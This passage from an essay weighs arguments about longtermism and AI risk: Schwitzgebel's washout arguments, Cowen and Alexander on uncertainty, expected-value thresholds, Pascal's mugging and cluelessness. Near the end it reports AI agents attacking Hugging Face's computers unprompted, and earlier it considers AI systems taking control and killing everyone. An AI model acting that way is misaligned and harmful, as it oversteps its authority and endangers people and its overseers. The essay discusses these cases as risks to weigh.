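Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, giving three arguments that nothing we can do now has more than a negligible expected benefit a billion years from now.

If the universe lasts forever, raising your hand may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, so their total value is undefined. Even a small chance that this is true undermines any calculation that adds up all future value. This is a serious problem for the method, but it has no special connection with AI or this century, since it equally undermines the comparison between giving money to charity and burning down a neighbour's house. Anyone who counts effects only up to a finite date avoids the problem, though Schwitzgebel says that doing so concedes that some of the future is too obscure to count.

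Schwitzgebel's second argument is that we cannot tell which actions would have good effects after a billion years. He supports it with arguments for conclusions that nobody wants. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent per century. The war would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years from 13.3 to 14.0 percent, which seems to justify starting it. Similarly, if we are likely to ruin the planet eventually, it might be better for us to die out peacefully now and leave it to the dolphins. Schwitzgebel recommends neither, but he thinks these stories are about as well supported as the longtermists' own, and that we choose between them by what pleases us.

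The parody works against a chain of numerical guesses but less well against lock-in, because a reader can have no idea whether an AI-enforced constitution would be good or bad in a billion years and still think that it would last. The claim that this century is pivotal is about how much depends on this century, not which way things will go.

The third argument does count against persistence. For a donation today to produce a trillion extra happy lives after a billion years, a long series of intermediate events has to go right. If that series has a 50 percent chance of failing each century, or about 0.7 percent a year, the chance that it lasts a billion years is less than one in 10 to the power of a million. Schwitzgebel then far more generously allows a 1 percent chance that humanity nearly eliminates the risk of extinction and locks in good values within 10,000 years, followed by a 1 percent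 chance of failure per million years. Even if humanity achieved this, the arrangement would have a 0.004 percent chance of lasting through the next billion years.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk stays constant. Believers in lock-in think the risk would fall as a regime or civilisation became more secure, which would make the result very different. Schwitzgebel considers this possible but doubts it, partly because he thinks creative descendants are unlikely to let us bind them to our values forever.

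This century's effects also don't have to last anywhere near a billion years for it to be pivotal. On Schwitzgebel's generous figures, an arrangement that got through the first 10,000 years would have a 99 percent chance of lasting another million years. He accepts that some present actions may have effects that stay good or bad on balance for a thousand years. He also thinks AI is worth taking seriously for its possible effects on our grandchildren and, "much more conjecturally, in six hundred years". So he rejects the grandest version of the claim but leaves room for a modest one.

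### Extinction

Human extinction would be permanent without anyone having to maintain it, whereas a constitution lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. We can call extinction permanent without predicting any wars, inventions or changes of opinion in the next million years, because there would be no people left to have them. We need to predict only whether extinction will happen this century, and the general doubt applies to that as it does to other predictions about the next 74 years.

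How much would be lost is a harder question, because it depends on how long humanity would otherwise have survived. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier version of Schwitzgebel's criticism, quotes him as saying that humanity can't survive a million years of existential risk at 1 in 100 per century. At that constant rate, the chance of surviving so long is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But the same rate gives humanity an expected future of 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have been writing. So even on Schwitzgebel's pessimistic assumption, extinction in this century would mean losing a great deal of history.

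In his Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Human extinction would therefore have only about a one-in-four chance of leaving it empty. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75 percent less in the long run than it first appears.

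His other qualification concerns AI. If AI systems took control and killed everyone, they would probably build their own civilisation, so the universe would not be empty. People who call this a loss for the long-run future must think that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. A thorough sceptic says nobody can make such judgements about the quality of the far future, but she can still object to AI takeover because it might kill eight billion people.

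### If nothing else lasts

Suppose a reader rejects the prediction of persistence and assumes that every effect of this century except extinction will have vanished by the year 3000. She must give up the stable galactic civilization and the idea that people alive now might settle the values of everyone who comes later. In the strict sense, this century could then be pivotal only if humanity went extinct during it. To estimate that risk, she could start with the 2022 tournament's forecast for extinction from AI by 2100, either the experts' 3 percent or the superforecasters' much lower figure, and add something for nuclear war and engineered diseases.

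Her doubts about persistence don't affect the other predictions. Multiplying Karnofsky's first two figures gives at least a one in three chance that AI arrives this century and humans soon stop being the main force in world events. She may think this estimate is much too high, but she needs a different reason, since it doesn't depend on what happens in the year 3000. An AI-enforced dictatorship that collapsed after 80 years wouldn't count in her assessment of the long run, even though billions of people would have lived and died under it.

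Ignorance doesn't justify complete rejection either. If a skeptic thinks a stable outcome is unlikely and cuts Karnofsky's conditional estimate for it from 50 percent to 10 percent, his three figures multiply to about 3 percent. That is in addition to the experts' median estimate for extinction from AI, which is about the same size.

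## What should be done while the doubt remains?

A sceptic who has cut Karnofsky's figures to a few percent still has to decide how to act on them. Many sceptics say we should stop theorising about the long run, since nobody can predict it, and do ordinary good, such as curing diseases or supporting research.

That advice needs two premises besides the doubt. One is that people can't usefully prepare for what they can't foresee. But a city pays for a fire brigade without knowing which houses will burn, though it knows roughly how many will.

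The other premise is that ordinary good doesn't depend on long-range forecasts. This is true of relieving suffering, because a patient cured today is better off whatever happens in 2100. It is less true of raising humanity's general capabilities. Karnofsky calls this "rowing", or moving the ship forward faster, as distinct from "steering" it somewhere better. The journalist Ezra Klein replied, in tweets that Cold Takes reprinted, that people should first ask where they want to steer and then whether rowing gets them closer. Someone who wants faster research for the sake of later centuries is predicting that it will benefit them. She can avoid that prediction by caring only about benefits in the next few decades, but then her advice rests on her values as well as on the limits of forecasting.

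### Cowen's argument for going ahead

Cowen's fullest argument about how to act under uncertainty is in his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", under American hegemony and without radical technological change, and he expected AI to end this. Nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, which helped to bring about both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen would still choose to have it.

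He thought the right response to predictions of extinction was "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also distrusted arguments for doom in particular, because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society holds together, so people who reason about the future from scratch become more pessimistic the longer they go on.

Cowen then considered whether to halt or slow AI. He argued that the old stability is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option, and that we should ask what we would gain from the upheaval. He thought AI could make intelligence more freely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American hegemony. If America waited, China might take the lead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", but he also supported work on alignment (making AI systems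 pursue the goals people intend) and had funded some of it.

Cowen's essay argues that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, yet it also predicts that AI will prolong American hegemony and that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms. If the argument is right, Cowen can't foresee either of those things. He could reply that AI will probably turn out well because fire and printing did, but he would then have to explain why those inventions are the right comparison.

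### Alexander's reply

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses "safe uncertainty fallacy" to mean reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". In his example, if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and that should not reassure anyone.

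Alexander considered three stronger versions of Cowen's argument. One is that Cowen might mean that inventions have never yet killed humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander replied that one could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. Another is that he might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But anyone can lengthen such a list, and its outcomes need not be equally likely.

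Or Cowen might mean that we should treat a danger as negligible until somebody proves it is real. Alexander compared this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

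He was right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. But his rule of assigning 50 percent under total uncertainty is no better than the list of a hundred outcomes, because both depend on how the question is worded. Someone who knows nothing about three rival outcomes can't give each of them 50 percent, since the total would be 150 percent.

Alexander also left unanswered Cowen's best point, which was that the alternative to AI was unsafe and unknown too. Cowen didn't claim that AI was safe because its effects were unknown. His point is a good reply to someone who assumes that the world would stay as it is if AI stopped. But people can leave a stable period at different speeds and with different precautions, so the point doesn't show that going ahead quickly is better than going ahead slowly.

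*‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a 2026 column in The Irish Times, starts from much the same uncertainty as Cowen but reaches the opposite conclusion, that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to choose between the two views. They differ over what would be lost by delaying and whether anyone could bring about a delay.

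### What Cowen has said since

Two months after the essay, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen said that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argued that the least productive sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy, and that many of these are governmental or subsidised and will be slow to use AI well. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he now thinks AI will raise annual growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 because of human bottlenecks. He still expects it to greatly disrupt jobs and status.

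This gives Karnofsky some of what he asked for in 2022, since it is a specific objection to the claim that automated research would cause explosive growth, and people can check it against growth figures. It is also a medium-term prediction about a radical technology, the kind of prediction Cowen had said nobody was good at making. Cowen can reasonably answer that slow institutions are easier to predict than inventions, but then radical agnosticism no longer covers everything about AI.

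Cowen has also challenged people who expect a catastrophe to trade on their forecasts. He argues that markets should show signs of danger before the disaster itself, so the worriers could make money and gain credibility. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* agrees that this works for milder harms. Fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped to more than double the share price of the security firm CrowdStrike in six months. But insurers struggle to price dangers with little data behind them, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, adds that people worried about AI safety mostly gave him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Those profits support their forecast that AI would become powerful, but not that it would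 be dangerous.

### The burden of proof

Before presenting his forecasts in August 2021, Karnofsky asked how strong the evidence for them had to be. Each reason for calling a claim too wild to believe is a reason for a prior against it, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome that prior.

How strong the evidence must be depends greatly on the prior. Karnofsky counted centuries, allowed for how early we live, and settled on a prior of about one in 1,000 that this century is the most important. Moving from there to his own estimate of 15 to 30 percent takes a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. Davidson's prior gives a 13 percent chance of human-level AI by 2060, and a ratio of only about 7 raises that to Karnofsky's 50 percent.

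Karnofsky took the objection from economic growth more seriously. Growth was not speeding up, which made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But a model that extrapolated from the whole of economic history implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author warned that it fitted the past imperfectly, so all it shows is that steady growth is not the only natural extrapolation. Matthew Barnett, who disputed many of Karnofsky's figures, agreed that the burden of proof was not "giant". He added that a 20 percent chance by 2100 still leaves a later date more likely.

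Karnofsky's main complaint about blanket doubt was that it is too general. Some people may one day live in the most important century, and he distrusts any rule of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. As it stands, this objection would also count against good rules. "Assume you have not won the lottery" misleads every winner, but it is a good rule for anyone who hasn't checked her ticket. The complaint does succeed against people who would refuse to look at the evidence. It also has some force when the rare mistake would be disastrous, because a rule that is almost always right can then still be a bad one to act on.

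The evidence required should depend on what someone is asking for. A government needs far more evidence to close an industry than a reader needs to spend a weekend on the question. Karnofsky's claim that even a mediocre record of futurism is good enough is most plausible for requests that need little evidence, since he used it to argue for more attention and not for any drastic policy.

### The probability at which preparing pays

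A simple calculation shows when the size of the discount matters. Suppose a $10 billion programme would prepare for a dangerous transition to advanced AI. If the danger arises, the programme has a 1 percent chance of preventing a loss of $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than the world produces in a year. With p for the chance that the danger arises, q for the chance that the programme then works, L for the loss and C for the cost, preparing is worthwhile if

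p × q × L > C

Here q × L is $1 trillion, so the threshold for p is 1 percent.

| Chance that the danger arises | Expected loss prevented | Result after the $10 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion gain |
| 3% | $30 billion | $20 billion gain |
| 1% | $10 billion | Break even |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $9 billion loss |

A sceptic who lowers the probability from 10 percent to 3 percent should still pay for the programme, but one who lowers it to 0.1 percent should not. Suppose a sceptic would put the probability at 17 percent, the figure Karnofsky's three estimates imply, if his argument is sound, and at 0.1 percent if it is not. Her overall estimate falls below the threshold for funding the programme only if she thinks the argument is less than about 5 percent likely to be sound. A poor record of past predictions can justify lowering the estimate a lot, but lowering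 it that far requires almost complete distrust of the argument.

### Predicting an event and steering it

The other numbers in the formula matter as much as the probability. If the programme had only a one in 10,000 chance of working, the threshold would be 100 percent, so the spending would only break even if the danger were certain to arise. Someone can therefore accept Karnofsky's forecast in full and still reject a particular plan. It is also possible to doubt the forecast and support a plan such as making AI laboratories more secure, because people can do that without knowing in which decade it will matter.

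Cowen's current position is largely about steering. In a 2026 column for The Free Press, he answered "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, and argued that the technology would keep growing even if some AI companies went bankrupt. The newsletter Faster, Please! also expresses doubt that the American government will slow AI, citing political polarisation and competition with China, or that profit-seeking companies will do so by themselves. More than a thousand people in the industry have signed a letter asking Washington to help them "deliberately pace the frontier", which suggests that many of them feel unable to slow down alone.

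Events in June 2026 count a little against this pessimism. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable, which returned a few weeks later. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira called the reasons for the ban boneheaded but welcomed the proof that a government could act. But halting one model for a few weeks is much easier than slowing an industry in several countries.

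### Pascal's mugging

When more is at stake, a lower probability is enough to make the programme worthwhile. If it guarded against human extinction, and we valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, a probability of about one in 8,000 would be enough. If we also counted trillions of future lives, almost any probability would be enough.

Philosophers call the resulting problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with an enormous reward obtained by magic. If Pascal gives this a one in a quadrillion chance, the mugger can offer ten quadrillion extra days of happy life, for an expected gain of ten days. However low Pascal's estimate, the mugger can offer more. A method that compares actions only by expected gain would therefore have Pascal hand over his wallet, and it can justify any other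 action in the same way.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but many small risks can add up. A government that ignored every risk below one in 5,000 would ignore a thousand independent risks of one in 10,000, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is nearly 10 percent. Another remedy is to limit how much value any outcome can have, in which case the size of the future stops mattering beyond some point.

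A danger with a 10 percent probability is too likely to count as a Pascal's mugging, and people routinely insure their homes against much less likely dangers. A useful test is whether the case for acting still holds when we count only people alive today and use a probability that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. The case for the $10 billion programme passes this test at 10 percent. Arguments that need both a tiny probability and trillions of future lives fail it, and a reader can reject them without rejecting the others.

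A probability can also be tiny because many people share a task. If 10,000 donors split the cost of the programme equally, and the danger has a 10 percent chance of arising, each donor's share of the chance of preventing the loss is one in 10 million. Such a small share is no reason for all of them to refuse, because together they would turn down a good investment.

### Not knowing whether an action helps

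In a 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Helping someone across a road may change who meets whom, and so which people exist centuries later. But we have no more reason to expect these effects to be bad than good, so we can ignore them. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may change the size of a population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good for later generations and that it would be bad.

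Complex cluelessness is a real problem for anyone trying to steer AI. Cowen supports alignment research and opposes a slowdown. In Shapira's interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, AI governance researcher Stephen Casper supports a pause and says he would halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about extinction than about a handful of companies wielding extremely powerful AI. Better forecasts of when AI will arrive would not settle the disagreement between Cowen and Casper.

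In the formula, q should therefore be the chance that a programme prevents the loss minus the chance that it causes one. If those chances are 1 percent and 0.9 percent, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the two chances are equal, no probability of danger justifies the programme.

Greaves's example is an ordinary good deed, so cluelessness can't be a reason to prefer ordinary good deeds. A sceptic can judge malaria nets by the lives they save soon and ignore effects she can't assess, but she must then let others judge work on AI the same way, by its effects on people now living.

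### The costs of attention and alarm

Money and attention spent on AI are not available for other things, so a plan can be worth its cost and still not be the best use of the money. At the rate Tarsney assumed for public health, $10 billion would buy 100 million years of healthy life. If humanity went extinct, the 8 billion people now alive would lose about 40 years each, or 320 billion years in total. A $10 billion programme with a 1 percent chance of preventing extinction would match the health spending only if extinction were otherwise about 3 percent likely. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefits of the health spending, because the best health programmes couldn't use all $10 billion at that rate.

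Attention can also go to the wrong people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the press treated such estimates as authoritative because they came from people who build AI, and ignored critics from other fields. This objection is a reason to ask a wider range of people, but it doesn't show that Hubinger's estimate is wrong.

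The alarm about population growth in the 1960s and 1970s did much worse damage. Many governments and lenders shared Ehrlich's fear of mass starvation and pressed poor countries to reduce births. After Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in 1975, Indian officials set sterilisation quotas and withheld wages, licences and other benefits from people who refused. Doctors performed about 8 million sterilisations in 1976–77. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the campaign. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in 1976 and praised the government's determination.

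Fear of overpopulation made coercion look responsible, and emergency powers let the government ignore people who objected. Cowen worries about the same effect of fear when he says that people alarmed by AI are too willing to empower the state. But fear of overpopulation also led governments to offer voluntary contraception and fund better crops, which did good even though the predicted famines never came.

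### Acting without settling the forecast

The Indian case suggests choosing measures that would still be worthwhile if the alarm proved false. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to check safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators could catch ordinary security failures even if transformative AI never came, and would provide evidence of how dangerous the systems are. The Irish Times mentions the suspicion that AI companies want a cartel and regulators who serve their interests, so even this measure could be harmful if the companies chose their own inspectors.

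Preferring actions that people can undo also helps. The withdrawal of Claude Fable was harmful, and thezvi called it a fiasco based on a misunderstanding in *AI #175*, but customers had the model back within weeks. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. Still, pauses can do permanent harm, such as when patients die before a treatment arrives, and a government that has gained a new power may keep it.

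Information can be valuable when a measure is too expensive to take now. Suppose that the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and that a $200 billion measure would then prevent $1 trillion of losses. Acting now would prevent an expected $100 billion of losses, which is less than the measure costs. If a reliable warning would come in time, the government could wait and pay only if the danger proved real, for an expected gain of $80 billion. If the warning had only a 50 percent chance of coming in time, waiting would still be worth $40 billion.

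Research can supply such warnings, but people shouldn't lower their estimate of a risk just because they expect research to be reassuring. Ben Garfinkel observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people tend to worry most about the existential risks that are hardest to analyse, and that it can be reasonable to start with an estimate of around 10 percent for such a risk. Research that settled the matter completely would then have a 90 percent chance of lowering the estimate to zero and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 100. The average of those outcomes is still 10 percent, so the estimate already accounts for the likely good news.

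Waiting for warning signs works only if people recognise one and can still respond. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei cited the attack when he called for slower AI development, while Trump stressed competition with China. Anyone who plans to wait should say in advance what would make them act. Otherwise they can keep dismissing incidents as minor until one does irreversible harm.
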